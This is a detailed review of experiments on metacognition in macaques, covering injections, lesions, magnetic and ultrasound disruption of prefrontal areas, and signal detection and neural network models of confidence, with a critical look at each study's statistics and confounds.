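A monkey could bet fairly well by using a simple rule, such as betting high whenever the test picture was the last in the list. That rule would raise phi over a whole session, because monkeys are usually right about the last picture. It couldn't raise phi among last-picture trials alone, because the monkey would bet high on all of them. Phi was still positive among those trials, and also among trials that tested the three earlier pictures.

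Response time is a more plausible alternative cue. The monkeys took longer over wrong answers than right ones, so a monkey that bet low after slow answers could have done better than chance without consulting its memory. However, response times before high and low bets did not differ significantly, either among right answers (P = 0.42) or among wrong ones (P = 0.32). This is decent evidence that untreated monkeys did not rely on response time, but it doesn't show what they did after an injection. Subias and colleagues describe a later experiment in which monkeys used their reaction time to judge their accuracy only while the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was disrupted. If E and O also switched to this cue, it would have raised their phi, and the measured impairment would understate how much the injection impaired their ability to bet on memory.

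### How brain imaging chose the two sites

The monkeys also did the task in an MRI scanner, for 2,247 trials in total. Miyamoto and colleagues compared brain activity at the moment of the memory answer between trials on which the monkey then bet high and trials on which it then bet low. They included only trials with correctly recognised pictures, so the two sets of trials did not differ in accuracy.

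Two sites, each on both sides of the brain, were more active before high bets. One was in area 9, on the upper surface of the prefrontal cortex near the area's border, and showed this difference for each of the three earlier pictures but not for the last one. The other was in area 6, at the front of the supplementary eye field, and showed the difference only for the last picture. The monkeys' bets tended to be better in sessions where the difference was larger (r = 0.48 for area 9 and the earlier pictures, r = 0.38 for area 6 and the last picture).

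The supplementary eye field got its name because electrical stimulation there makes the eyes move, but Middlebrooks and Sommer had also linked its neurons to bets on visual decisions. Monkeys E and O answered and bet by hand, so trouble with eye movements is unlikely to explain bad bets. Nobody had previously reported a function for the site in area 9.

A monkey that is about to bet high also expects more juice, so its brain activity might reflect that expectation instead of confidence in its memory. Miyamoto and colleagues cite two findings against this explanation. Activity in the ventral tegmental area and the amygdala, two regions known to respond to reward, differed between high and low bets when the monkey placed the bet but not when it gave the memory answer. High bets on new pictures were also accompanied by activity mainly in the parietal cortex, at sites that barely overlapped with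 those for seen pictures, although a high bet earned the same juice in both cases.

These arguments are reasonable, but a betting task can't fully separate confidence in an answer from expectation of reward, because the chance of winning a high bet is the chance of having answered correctly. In their 2026 ultrasound study, Miyamoto and colleagues got around this by letting monkeys choose between two kinds of task. In one, the direction of the dots could be hard to judge, but a correct judgement always earned juice. In the other, the direction was obvious, but juice came only with a certain probability. Activity in prefrontal area 45a followed the chance of judging correctly, while activity in a nearby area, 47/12o, followed the chance of a reward that did not depend on the monkey's skill. This supports the idea that the prefrontal cortex handles the two separately, though the study concerned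 predictions about a coming task and involved different areas from the 2017 sites.

Attention is another possible confound, because a monkey may attend more closely to a picture it remembers well. Miyamoto and colleagues checked area 9/46v, which earlier work had tied to visual attention, and found that its activity differed between earlier and last pictures. They conclude that attention alone can't explain the activity they found. This is the weaker of their replies, because area 9/46v favoured the earlier pictures, just as the site in area 9 did. The result would also fit the idea that recalling an earlier picture takes more attention.

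The imaging therefore can't establish what the two sites do, but the experimenters used it to choose where to inject and to make a specific prediction for each site beforehand.

### What the injections changed

On a muscimol day, the monkey first did about 60 trials with bets. The experimenters then injected 1.5 microlitres of muscimol on each side of the brain, at a depth of one millimetre, and saw the neurons there fall quiet. Between 30 and 90 minutes later, the monkey did about 60 more trials. Each site had nine muscimol days, five with monkey E and four with monkey O. On other days the experimenters injected saline (eight days per site) or nothing (26 days).

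| | Bets on the three earlier pictures | Bets on the last picture | Bets on new pictures | Recognition (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscimol in area 9 | Phi fell (P = 0.0014) | No significant fall | No significant fall | No significant change |
| Muscimol in area 6 | No significant fall | Phi fell (P = 0.046) | No significant fall | No significant change |
| Saline at either site | No significant fall | No significant fall | No significant fall | – |

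The effect of the site depended on the kind of picture (P = 0.007), while the same test on the saline days found no significant dependence (P = 0.66). The two sites therefore form a double dissociation between bets on earlier pictures and bets on the last one. Testing this dependence directly is better than comparing significant with non-significant results, because two effects may fall on either side of the significance threshold by chance.

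Drowsiness, thirst, a new tolerance of time-outs or a change in the monkey's attention to the bet targets can't easily explain this pattern, because each block mixed all kinds of trial and used the same two targets.

It is less clear whether the injections changed only metacognitive sensitivity or also the confidence level, because a large drop in high bets can lower phi too. Miyamoto and colleagues repeated the analysis with meta-d′ minus d′, which depends somewhat less on the number of high bets, and found the same crossover between sites and pictures (P = 0.039). Rahnev's warning about subtracting d′ matters little here, because d′ hardly changed. Together, the two measures make a loss of metacognitive sensitivity the more likely explanation.

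The evidence that recognition was spared is also less conclusive than the published P > 0.9 for the change in d′ suggests, because that value includes a correction for multiple tests that pushes P values towards 1. If a monkey recognised 70% of the listed pictures and wrongly accepted 25% of the new ones, nine days with 60 trials before and 60 after the injection would estimate the average change in d′ only to within about 0.3, on a starting value of about 1.2. A modest loss of memory could therefore have gone unnoticed. To explain the impaired bets, though, that loss would have to be confined to the earlier pictures after one injection and to the last picture after the other. A large change of that kind is unlikely, because the monkeys were still better at recognising the first and last pictures after each injection.

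### A baseline from days without an injection

A monkey's bets can change over a session even when no brain area is silenced. On days without an injection, monkey E's phi for the last picture fell by an average of 0.20 between the first and second blocks of trials. Miyamoto and colleagues therefore subtracted each monkey's average change on these days from its results on injection days, so that an ordinary decline would not be mistaken for an effect of muscimol.

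They add that the crossover between sites and pictures was just as strong without the subtraction, and report identical statistics. This isn't extra evidence, because the correction had to cancel out when they compared the sites. For a given monkey and kind of picture, it was the same whichever site they injected, and each site had the same number of days from each monkey. The correction does affect the separate tests of whether phi fell. For the last picture, it made the fall look smaller in both monkeys, so it can't explain the effect in area 6.

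### Few trials and two animals

Of 60 trials, about 30 showed a picture from the list. If the four positions came up equally often, about 22 of those tested one of the first three pictures and only seven or eight tested the last.

With so few trials, a single bet can change phi a lot. For example, if the monkey gets six of eight last-picture trials right and bets high on four of the right answers and neither of the wrong ones, phi is 0.58. If one of those high bets moves from a right answer to a wrong one, phi drops to 0. If the monkey makes no errors, phi can't be calculated.

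Averaging over days reduces this noise without biasing the results towards either site. But the nine days of muscimol in area 6 yielded only about 70 last-picture trials after the injection, from two monkeys combined, whereas Rahnev recommends at least 100 per subject. The corresponding total for area 9 and the earlier pictures is about 200. The area 9 half of the double dissociation therefore deserves more trust than the area 6 half.

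The two monkeys' results went in the same direction, but in separate analyses the crossover between sites and pictures was significant for monkey O (P = 0.02) and not for monkey E (P = 0.10). A direct comparison found no sign that the two animals differed (P = 0.72). The group P values treat each day as a data point, so they are evidence about what these two monkeys would do on further days and much weaker evidence about other macaques.

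The order of the conditions was also fixed, with muscimol first, then a day without an injection, then saline. If the monkeys were slowly improving, the saline days would have benefited. This matters less because the main comparisons are between trials before and after an injection on the same day, and between the two sites, rather than between muscimol and saline days. Practice over the weeks also doesn't explain why one site would affect the earlier pictures and the other the last one.

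### Area 10 and pictures the monkey had not seen

Silencing area 9 or area 6 had no clear effect on bets about new pictures, so some other part of the brain presumably supports those bets. One candidate is area 10, the frontopolar cortex at the very front of the brain. In the 2017 scans, it was slightly more active before high bets on new pictures, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for searching the whole brain.

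Miyamoto, Setsuie and colleagues (2018), in *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience*, followed this up with the same kind of task, this time searching the brain for areas where activity rose and fell with the quality of the monkeys' bets. Juntendo University's Japanese press release, *「無知の知」を生み出す脳の仕組みを解明！* (2018), explains that bet quality for new pictures was how much more often a monkey bet high after correctly calling a new picture "not seen" than after getting one wrong. Only activity in area 10, on both sides of the brain, predicted this measure. Activity in area 10 did not predict the quality of bets on pictures the monkey had seen, which correlated with activity in area 9 instead.

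The experimenters then injected muscimol into the spots in area 10 that they had found in the scans, with saline as a control. Muscimol made the monkeys' bets on new pictures worse, but not their bets on pictures they had seen, and the monkeys could still tell new pictures from old ones. A monkey would push the joystick towards "not seen" as accurately as before, but would no longer reserve its high bets for the trials on which that answer was right.

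Area 10 seems to work with other regions. During the task, its activity became more synchronised with that of the hippocampus, which is essential for forming and retrieving memories. Juntendo University's English account (2018) adds that areas 9 and 10 have strong functional connections and suggests that they cooperate. Miyamoto and colleagues argue that new pictures need separate treatment because a monkey can confirm a memory by finding it, but can confirm that something is new only by searching more widely and finding nothing.

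Signal detection theory doesn't require a separate search for novelty, because the familiarity of the test picture can be the evidence for both answers and for the bet. On this theory, it is surprising that an injection can impair bets on new pictures but not on familiar ones. This could happen if area 10 conveyed only the part of the familiarity scale below the criterion for answering "old". The 2018 results can't distinguish this possibility from a separate search for novelty.

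### A dislike of one answer

The 2018 pattern could also arise without any loss of self-knowledge. When the test picture is new, "not seen" is always right and "seen" is always wrong. When the picture comes from the list, the reverse is true. A preference for betting on one of the two answers will therefore raise phi for one kind of picture and lower it for the other.

A hypothetical monkey answers correctly 75% of the time but cannot tell which of its answers are correct. It bets high after 60% of its "seen" answers and 40% of its "not seen" answers, only because it prefers betting on pictures to betting on symbols. Its phi is 0.17 for pictures from the list and −0.17 for new ones. A reader could wrongly conclude from those two values that the monkey can judge its answers about pictures it has seen but not about new ones.

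If silencing area 10 made the monkeys reluctant to bet high after choosing the symbol for "not seen", their phi for new pictures would fall in this way. Their phi for seen pictures should then have risen, because their wrong answers about those pictures were also "not seen" and would have attracted fewer high bets. Juntendo University reports no effect on bets about seen pictures, which counts against the idea. In the 2017 experiment, too, neither monkey favoured one answer over the other when betting before the injections (P = 0.27 for E and 0.86 for O). But phi is noisy, so a small rise for seen pictures would be easy to miss. A cleaner test would be whether, after answering "not seen", the monkey still bet high more often on new pictures than on old ones it had forgotten.

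The 2017 double dissociation doesn't have this weakness. The earlier pictures and the last picture were all in the list, so "seen" was the right answer for all of them. A preference for one answer would therefore have shifted phi in the same direction for both the earlier pictures and the last one.

### What "awareness of ignorance" means here

University of Tokyo's *Neural origins of 'awareness of ignorance'* (2018) presents the area 10 result with a reference to Socrates, who knew that he knew nothing. The comparison is loose, because a monkey that bets high on "not seen" is sure that the picture was not in the list. A monkey that can't tell whether it saw the picture is more like Socrates, and it should bet low whether the picture is old or new.

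In a later conference abstract, *Identification and disruption of neural networks for metacognition to generate strategic actions*, Miyamoto describes area 9 as reading out confidence in memory and area 10 as reading out confidence in novelty. This plainer description is closer to what the monkeys did. If the 2018 experiment reused its pictures from day to day, as the 2017 one had, even the "novel" pictures were familiar, and the monkeys were judging whether they had seen them in the last few seconds.

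In people, area 10 seems to matter for confidence in more than novelty, which doesn't quite fit this division. *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information*, a human study of judgements about future performance, cites work in which damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex impaired people's confidence in visual decisions they had just made, and in which magnetic stimulation of area 10 changed people's confidence in past answers. Area 10 is also much larger in humans, and in macaques it may serve only some of the same functions.

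### Slower bets, smaller impairments

Neither injection experiment made the monkeys bet at random on everything, perhaps partly because a slower process can make up for some of the loss. Miyamoto, Setsuie and Miyashita (2022) infer this in a follow-up, *Conversion of concept-specific decision confidence into integrative introspection in primates*, which found that the longer the monkeys took to place a bet after a frontal area had been disrupted, the less impaired they were.

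Their candidate is an area at the back of the brain, the posterior inferior parietal lobe. It was more active when the monkey chose the better bet for the answer it had given, whether that bet was high or low. RIKEN's *Region at back of the macaque brain weighs confidence in memories* (2022) describes a proposed sequence in which the parietal area combines input from the three prefrontal sites and passes the result to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which puts the bet into action. Miyamoto's abstract adds that silencing area 9 or area 10 impaired betting less when the parietal area was more active.

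These are correlations, and a monkey may bet slowly and well on the same trials simply because it is trying harder. Silencing the parietal area together with area 9 would be a better test, since slow bets should then lose their advantage. If the explanation is right, muscimol in area 9 removed a quick route to the information that a good bet requires but left the information intact, and the monkey could sometimes reach it by another route. If the brain can compensate this way within a single trial, it might compensate much better in the months after a permanent lesion.

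## 2019 to the 2020s: lesions and magnetic stimulation test the prefrontal result

Monkeys with permanent prefrontal lesions give some idea of how far the brain can compensate for the damage. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, studied three macaques that had lost the superior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer surface of the frontal lobes. They compared these animals with three that had lost the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and seven that had not had surgery. The lesioned monkeys did the tests an average of 22 months after their operations.

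Each trial began with a red cross on a touch screen. The monkey touched the cross and then a blue square, and after a delay it saw two identical red crosses, one of them in the original place. Touching that one earned a banana-flavoured pellet. In one version of the task, the crosses were always far apart and the delay varied from 1 to 16 seconds. In the other, the delay was always one second and the distance between the crosses varied from 5 to 23 centimetres. In this spacing version, the monkeys worked until they had earned 150 pellets. That took about 210 trials, so they were right about 71% of the time.

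### Speed as a stand-in for confidence

These monkeys had not been trained to bet, so Kwok and colleagues took response time as a proxy for confidence. They split each monkey's answers at its median response time, counted the fast ones as high confidence and the slow ones as low, and used these categories in place of bets to calculate phi and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′.

This is partly justified because strong evidence tends to produce fast answers, and a monkey that has never learned to bet can't have learned tricks for betting well. Untrained monkeys may also have a confidence signal that such a measure could detect. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (2025) estimates confidence from the activity of parietal neurons in monkeys that had never learned to report it, though this doesn't show that the monkeys used the signal.

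But a monkey gained nothing by answering quickly when it was right and slowly when it was wrong, so its speed isn't a confidence report in the sense used here. Attention also affects speed, as Kwok and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure shows whether fast answers were more often right, which could happen without the monkey judging its own memory.

### Impaired in one version of the task

In the spacing version, the unoperated monkeys and those with orbitofrontal lesions were right more often when they answered quickly, but those with dorsolateral lesions were not (P = 0.70). Phi and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ both differed between the groups (P = 0.036 and 0.028). The dorsolateral group scored lower than the controls, while the orbitofrontal group did not differ from them.

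Kwok and colleagues conclude that the dorsolateral lesion left spatial memory intact and impaired the monkeys' insight into it. The evidence for intact memory is weak, because the difference in accuracy between the groups only just missed significance (P = 0.061). Group membership explains about 46% of the variation in accuracy between monkeys and 55% of the variation in the ratio, as calculated from the published statistics. That is a small difference on which to base a dissociation, especially with only 12 animals (one control didn't finish this version).

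The measure was also weak in healthy animals. Kwok and colleagues shuffled each monkey's fast and slow labels 1,000 times to estimate phi by chance. In the spacing version, only two of the six controls had a phi above 95% of their shuffled values, although the controls as a group were clearly above chance. The three monkeys with dorsolateral lesions each had a phi near the middle of their shuffled values.

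The groups did not differ in the delay version (P = 0.47 for phi and 0.49 for the ratio). Kwok and colleagues suggest that the superior dorsolateral cortex matters most when spatial difficulty changes from trial to trial. But the delays also changed unpredictably, and the monkeys were less accurate and slower after long ones. A monkey that is slow and often wrong after 16 seconds, but fast and usually right after one second, will get a positive phi even if it monitors nothing. In the spacing version, response times did not change significantly with the distance between the crosses, so this effect was mostly absent. The delay version may therefore have been less sensitive to a deficit. It is also uncertain whether the lesion affected one version more than the other, since a direct test was not significant (P = 0.080 for the ratio and 0.206 for phi).

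Kwok and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment in which the same monkeys matched shapes or colours under a rule that changed without warning. This experiment had 3,000 trials per monkey, and the dorsolateral lesion had no significant effect on the link between speed and accuracy. The monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions did very badly at this task, so their normal results with the crosses weren't due to lesions too small to have an effect.

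Earlier work in rats had implicated the orbitofrontal cortex in confidence about smells. Kwok and colleagues suggest that this region may support confidence in perception but not in memory. The difference in method is at least as likely an explanation, since the rats showed their confidence by how long they waited for a reward.

If the dorsolateral deficit is real, the brain had not compensated for it in almost two years. The normal results in the other tasks are harder to interpret, because the missing area may never have contributed to those tasks, or other areas may have taken over. Monkeys can compensate quickly for the loss of a brain area, and *Deficits in decision making* notes that silencing the parietal area LIP has not had consistent effects on their choices.

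### A magnetic pulse during the judgement

A brief disruption gives the brain less time to compensate. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces a short magnetic pulse that induces an electric current in the tissue below. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, used single pulses and a better measure of confidence than speed.

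Four monkeys learned a perceptual task and a memory task. In the perceptual task, they saw two pictures and chose the one with the higher resolution (or the lower, for some of the monkeys). In the memory task, they watched a four-second video clip and chose whichever of two frames had come earlier. After a correct choice, the monkey earned water only if it kept a hand on the chosen picture for long enough, and the required time varied unpredictably between 5.25 and 11.25 seconds. A wrong choice earned nothing however long the monkey waited. Waiting was worthwhile only if the monkey was likely to be right, so the waiting time serves as a confidence report. On about a fifth of correct trials, Cai and colleagues held back the water until the monkey let go, to measure how long it was willing to wait.

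Only two of the monkeys, Uranus and Neptune, had the head-posts needed for stimulation, and they received it only during the perceptual task. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a pulse impairs confidence in memory. Cai and colleagues aimed the coil at area 46d in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. On ten days they delivered real pulses, and on ten others they turned the coil 90 degrees, which kept the sound and vibration but directed the field away from the brain. In one block each day the pulse came 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared, and in another it came 100 milliseconds after the monkey's choice.

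Real pulses during the judgement lowered the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ in both monkeys (P = 0.002 for Neptune and 0.013 for Uranus). Pulses after the choice had no significant effect. With the coil turned away, each extra second of waiting was associated with 16% higher odds of being right for Neptune and 19% higher odds for Uranus. With real pulses during the judgement, waiting time was practically unrelated to being right in both monkeys.

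The monkeys' average waiting time did not change significantly, so the pulse had not simply made them more cautious. It changed which trials they gave up on. When they let go too early to earn water, their answers were more often correct after real pulses than after sham ones. Subias and colleagues interpret such results as monkeys knowing something but behaving as if they didn't. That fits these abandoned trials well, but the monkeys also waited too long after some wrong answers.

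With sham pulses, the monkeys waited longer after correct answers when the pictures differed more, and gave up sooner after errors. The distance model of confidence predicts this pattern, as it did for the pulvinar neurons. Magnetic pulses during the judgement eliminated the pattern.

Unchanged accuracy is only weak evidence that the pulses left vision intact, because the computer adjusted the difficulty as the monkey worked and would have hidden a moderate loss of vision by making the pictures easier to tell apart. How different the pictures had to be is a better measure, and it did not change significantly in either monkey, although the result for Uranus was close to significance (P = 0.074). Accuracy also rose with the difference between the pictures in much the same way with real and sham pulses, so a visual loss large enough to explain the result is unlikely.

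A turned coil may not reproduce the feeling of a real pulse on the scalp. The pulses after the choice are a good control for this, since they were also real and had no effect on confidence. A tap on the head could still be more distracting while the monkey is looking at the pictures, but that distraction should also have made the judgement itself harder.

Cai and colleagues infer that area 46d contributes to confidence early, while the monkey is still judging the pictures. Their evidence supports an early contribution but doesn't exclude a later one, because they tested only one moment of a several-second wait. According to *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence*, a delay before the report, as in waiting-time tasks, may encourage subjects to work out their confidence after deciding. A monkey could therefore work out much of its confidence well after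 the pulse.

### When response time began to predict confidence

Response time did not predict waiting time in the four monkeys without stimulation, or in Uranus and Neptune with sham pulses. After real pulses during the judgement, these two monkeys gave up waiting sooner when they had taken longer to answer (r = −0.195). The difference between real and sham pulses was significant (P = 0.025).

Slow answers were somewhat more likely to be wrong in every condition, so hesitation was a weak clue to accuracy. An observer timing the monkey could use the same clue. Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys normally used an inner signal about their evidence, and used their own hesitation when the pulse disrupted that signal. If they are right, a monkey's confidence reports can be better than chance even when it has no access to the evidence behind its answer. Betting or waiting slightly better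 than chance after a lesion would then be weak evidence that self-monitoring had survived.

However, the correlation is small, with response time accounting for about 4% of the variation in waiting time, and the data come from two animals. The pulse could also have produced the correlation without any change of strategy, by unsettling the monkey more on some trials so that it both answered slowly and lost patience. Researchers could separate the two explanations by slowing the monkey's answers, for instance by making it reach further. A monkey that relies on its own hesitation should then give up sooner, even though its evidence is as good as before.

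Response speed is related to accuracy, but in Cai's undisturbed monkeys it had no detectable relation to how confident they acted. This casts some doubt on the lesion study, which used response time as a substitute for confidence. The two experiments also found different impairments. After the lesion, speed no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. After the magnetic pulses, it still did (r = −0.09, compared with −0.13 for sham pulses, a difference that could easily be chance), but waiting time did not.

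### Mixed results in people

Human experiments are a reason for caution about effects of this size. Cai and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues applied magnetic stimulation to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and reported a loss of metacognitive sensitivity with no change in visual performance. Daniel Bor and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2017 and did not find the loss.

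In 2018 Medha Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev gave people three magnetic pulses over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 250 to 450 milliseconds after the stimulus. According to Cai and colleagues, the pulses changed how confident people were but not how well their confidence separated right from wrong answers. Cai and colleagues propose that the brain works out how reliable a judgement is before it sets the level of confidence, so their own pulse, which came sooner after the stimulus, interfered with a different step. This would explain why the two results differ, but the experiments also differed in species, number of pulses and task.

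### Ultrasound and the choice of a task

In their 2026 study, Miyamoto and colleagues had monkeys choose between a dot judgement that could be hard and an easy one with an uncertain reward. The monkeys chose before making the judgement, so their choice showed how well they expected to do. The researchers also used ultrasound to disrupt areas 45a and 47/12o in three monkeys, over 80 sessions that included control stimulation.

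Normally, the monkeys were more likely to choose the dot task when they had a better chance of judging the dots correctly. After ultrasound in area 45a, on the lower outer surface of the frontal lobe, a better chance made them less likely to choose it. They mostly avoided the clear dots, which they would probably have judged correctly. Yet once they had chosen a task, they performed it as well as in the other conditions (P = 0.70). Ultrasound in area 47/12o weakened the influence of the reward probability that didn't depend on the monkey's skill.

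The monkeys were turning down tests they could pass, as monkeys had after the pulvinar injections, but this time the researchers could see which tests. An animal that had only become more cautious should still have preferred clear dots to unclear ones. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that the monkeys could no longer estimate their chances of success and began to avoid the option that depended on those chances. The monkeys had never favored the unclear dots, so the change appeared mainly with the clear ones.

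The result is less specific to self-knowledge than this account implies. The monkeys could see how clear the dots were before choosing, so the ultrasound may have disrupted their use of a visible cue they had learned to associate with success. When both options depended only on chance, disrupting area 45a also seemed to make choices somewhat worse. That effect was not significant (P = 0.076), but neither was its difference from the effect of disrupting area 47/12o (P = 0.64).

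### Comparing the prefrontal studies

The table includes the 2017 injections, which impaired monkeys' bets on their memories.

| Study | Method and site | Monkeys | Confidence measure | What changed | What did not change significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyamoto and colleagues (2017) | Muscimol in area 9 or area 6 | 2 | High or low bet after the answer | How well bets matched accuracy, for different pictures at each site | Recognition |
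| Kwok and colleagues | Permanent lesion of superior dorsolateral cortex | 3, plus 7 controls | Speed of the answer | How well speed matched accuracy when spacing varied | Accuracy (P = 0.061), and the same match when delay varied |
| Cai and colleagues | Magnetic pulse over right area 46d | 2 | Time spent waiting for a reward | How well waiting matched accuracy, if the pulse came during the judgement | Accuracy and average waiting time |
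| Miyamoto and colleagues (2026) | Ultrasound in area 45a | 3 | Choice of task before the judgement | How the chance of success affected the choice | Accuracy on the chosen task |

In all four studies, disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex weakened the relation between the monkeys' chance of being right and some other behaviour, without significantly reducing accuracy. The agreement is encouraging because the methods have different weaknesses. An injection's effect might come partly from inserting the needle, which magnetic stimulation doesn't require. A lesion's effect might reflect months of reorganisation in the brain, which cannot explain the effect of an injection.

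But the studies are not replications of one another. Kwok's lesion removed the outer part of area 9 and the upper part of area 46, which included much of the tissue that the other researchers had injected or stimulated. If that tissue supports confidence in both memory and perception, the lesion should have had broad effects, but with the crosses it had an effect in only one version of the task. Either the brain can later do without the contribution that the other methods reveal, or response time is too crude to show the rest of the damage. Testing monkeys with the same lesion on bets or waiting times would help decide between these explanations.

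Results from perception may not carry over to memory either. In Cai's four undisturbed monkeys, accuracy in the two tasks tended to rise and fall together from day to day (r = 0.27), but the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was not significantly correlated between tasks (r = 0.11). Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that monkeys monitor memory and perception partly separately. But daily estimates of the ratio are noisy, and noise alone would weaken the correlation.

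The main tests in the magnetic and ultrasound experiments, like those in the 2017 study, treat days, sessions or trials as the data points, so they are weak evidence about other macaques. Kwok and colleagues made comparisons between animals, which is the right approach for a claim about macaques in general, but their measure of confidence was the least direct.

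## What the monkey experiments show about knowing and reporting

After prefrontal injections and magnetic pulses, monkeys answered about as accurately as before, but their bets and waiting times followed their accuracy less closely. A much simpler account fits these results without assuming that the monkeys knew the answer but no longer knew that they knew it.

### One evidence value, two readings

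In the signal detection account of confidence, the monkey's answer and its bet both depend on the same measure of evidence. The answer depends on which side of the criterion the evidence falls, and the bet depends on how far the evidence is from the criterion.

The process that reads the evidence to place the bet can fail on its own. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* describes a model in which random noise is added to the evidence used for the bet. More noise lowers meta-d′, but accuracy stays the same because the noise doesn't affect the answer.

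The table compares added noise with a higher threshold for betting. The hypothetical monkey's evidence averages 1 in favour of the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 1, so its d′ is 2. Before any change, it bets high whenever the evidence favours its answer by more than 1. The noise in the middle column has a standard deviation of 1.7. The last column has no added noise, but the monkey bets high only when the evidence favours its answer by more than 1.5.

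| | Before | Noise in the reading for the bet | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| High bets overall | 52% | 53% | 31% |
| High bets after correct answers | 59% | 56% | 37% |
| High bets after errors | 14% | 39% | 4% |
| Phi | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The noise barely changes how often the monkey bets high, but it nearly triples the share of errors that get a high bet. The higher threshold makes high bets rarer after both right and wrong answers, and in an opt-out task it would only add escapes. The effects of the 2017 injections into areas 9 and 6 resemble those of noise. The extra escapes after Komura's pulvinar injections could reflect either noise or a higher threshold, since nobody reported whether they still fell on the trials with the weakest evidence.

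The results therefore support a reading stage that can fail separately, because information that was good enough for the answer did not fully reach the bet. They don't show where the information was lost. *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* mentions that the evidence might also fade from working memory before the subject judges its confidence. Miyamoto's monkeys waited at least four seconds between answering and betting, so an injection that made the evidence fade faster could have impaired the bets without affecting the reading stage. Fading explains the magnetic pulse results less well, because pulses after the choice, when the monkeys still had to remember the evidence, had no significant effect.

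A reading stage can also be very simple. Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, trained an artificial neural network to judge whether a striped patch tilted left or right. The network earned a reward for a correct judgement and could opt out for a smaller, guaranteed one. It learned only from these rewards. When the experimenters raised the strength of the signal and the noise together, keeping accuracy the same, it opted out less often, as animals are known to do.

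That training only required the network to learn a link between some internal signal and the safe option, not to represent itself as a judge that might be mistaken. A monkey could also bet this way using only such a link. Monkeys may well do more than this, but bets that track accuracy are not evidence that they do.

### Two kinds of metamemory, and a result of "no change"

The 2017 double dissociation is between bets on two kinds of memory. Under the model, it suggests that there are two routes from memory to the bet, but it does not separate memory from the monkey's judgement of its memory.

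That would also require researchers to impair the answers while sparing the bets, but destroying the evidence would impair both. *How to measure metacognition* describes the extreme case, in which a subject who performs at chance is right only by luck, so nothing inside the subject could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The damage would instead have to affect the step between the evidence and the answer. A monkey with such damage would sometimes pick the wrong picture and then bet low, much as a typist can hit the wrong key and notice at once. Its meta-d′ would be higher than its d′. None of the interventions on monkeys described so far has produced this pattern.

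Until one does, betting may just be easier to disrupt than answering, since an answer requires only knowing which option the evidence favors, while a bet requires knowing how strongly. The 2017 crossover makes a general impairment unlikely, but each injection might still have weakened one kind of memory too slightly for the recognition test to detect.

The smallest drop in accuracy that an experiment can reliably detect depends on the number of trials. Suppose a monkey answers 75% of trials correctly, and the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 70% at the usual significance level. If the trials are independent, they need about 1,250 before the injection and 1,250 after it. Miyamoto and colleagues had roughly 540 before and 540 after at each site, so they could reliably detect only drops of at least seven or eight percentage points.

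A non-significant difference could mean that recognition stayed the same or that there were too few trials to detect a change. A Bayes factor can distinguish these possibilities because it compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, such as a change and no change. *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence*, a study of human judgements, used Bayes factors to check that two conditions were equally difficult. Under the guidelines it followed, a factor between 1 and 3 is hardly worth mentioning, one between 3 and 20 is positive evidence, and one between 20 and 150 is strong evidence. In a monkey experiment, a factor of 20 in favour of unchanged recognition would justify the word "spared" much better than a high P value does.

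### Lost confidence without a damaged confidence part

A real loss of metacognitive sensitivity may result from damage far from anything that deals with confidence. Webb and colleagues found an example in networks they had trained to recognise images, including handwritten digits. Shared layers processed each image and fed two outputs, one that named the digit and another that estimated the probability that this answer was right. The training images varied in contrast and amount of visual noise.

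Webb and colleagues imitated damage to V1 by multiplying all activity in the first layer by 0.01. The remaining activity stood for visual signals that reach the brain by other routes. Averaged over 100 networks, d′ remained high but meta-d′ fell to about zero, whereas in undamaged networks meta-d′ was about equal to d′. The damaged networks were also less confident, and the distribution of their confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers. The researchers set new boundaries between confidence ratings from each condition's own outputs, so the fall in meta-d′ was not merely the result of confidence dropping below an old threshold.

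These networks also developed something close to the one-value model without being designed to. In networks that chose between two digits, two dimensions accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the last shared layer. Activity along one predicted the choice, and activity along the other predicted confidence. The confidence value was close to the absolute value of the choice value, so it measured distance from the boundary.

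Yet a uniform shrinking of the evidence can't explain the collapse of meta-d′. If every distance were a hundred times smaller, the clearest trials would still have the largest distances, and bets based on their order would be just as good. A more likely reason is that the damaged first layer sent on activity unlike any the confidence output had been trained on, since the training images never had less than a tenth of full contrast. Enough of the pattern still survived to identify the digit.

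Someone who saw only the damaged network's behaviour might wrongly conclude that a part responsible for confidence was broken. Similarly, G.Y.'s bets in the blind half of his visual field followed his accuracy poorly, but damage to V1 could be enough to explain that, even if every area that deals with confidence is healthy.

Disturbing early vision does not always lower confidence, because the effect depends on the kind of damage as well as its location. When Webb and colleagues added random noise to the first layer instead of reducing its activity, d′ fell but confidence rose. They interpreted this as matching an experiment in which weak magnetic stimulation of V1 made people less accurate but more confident.

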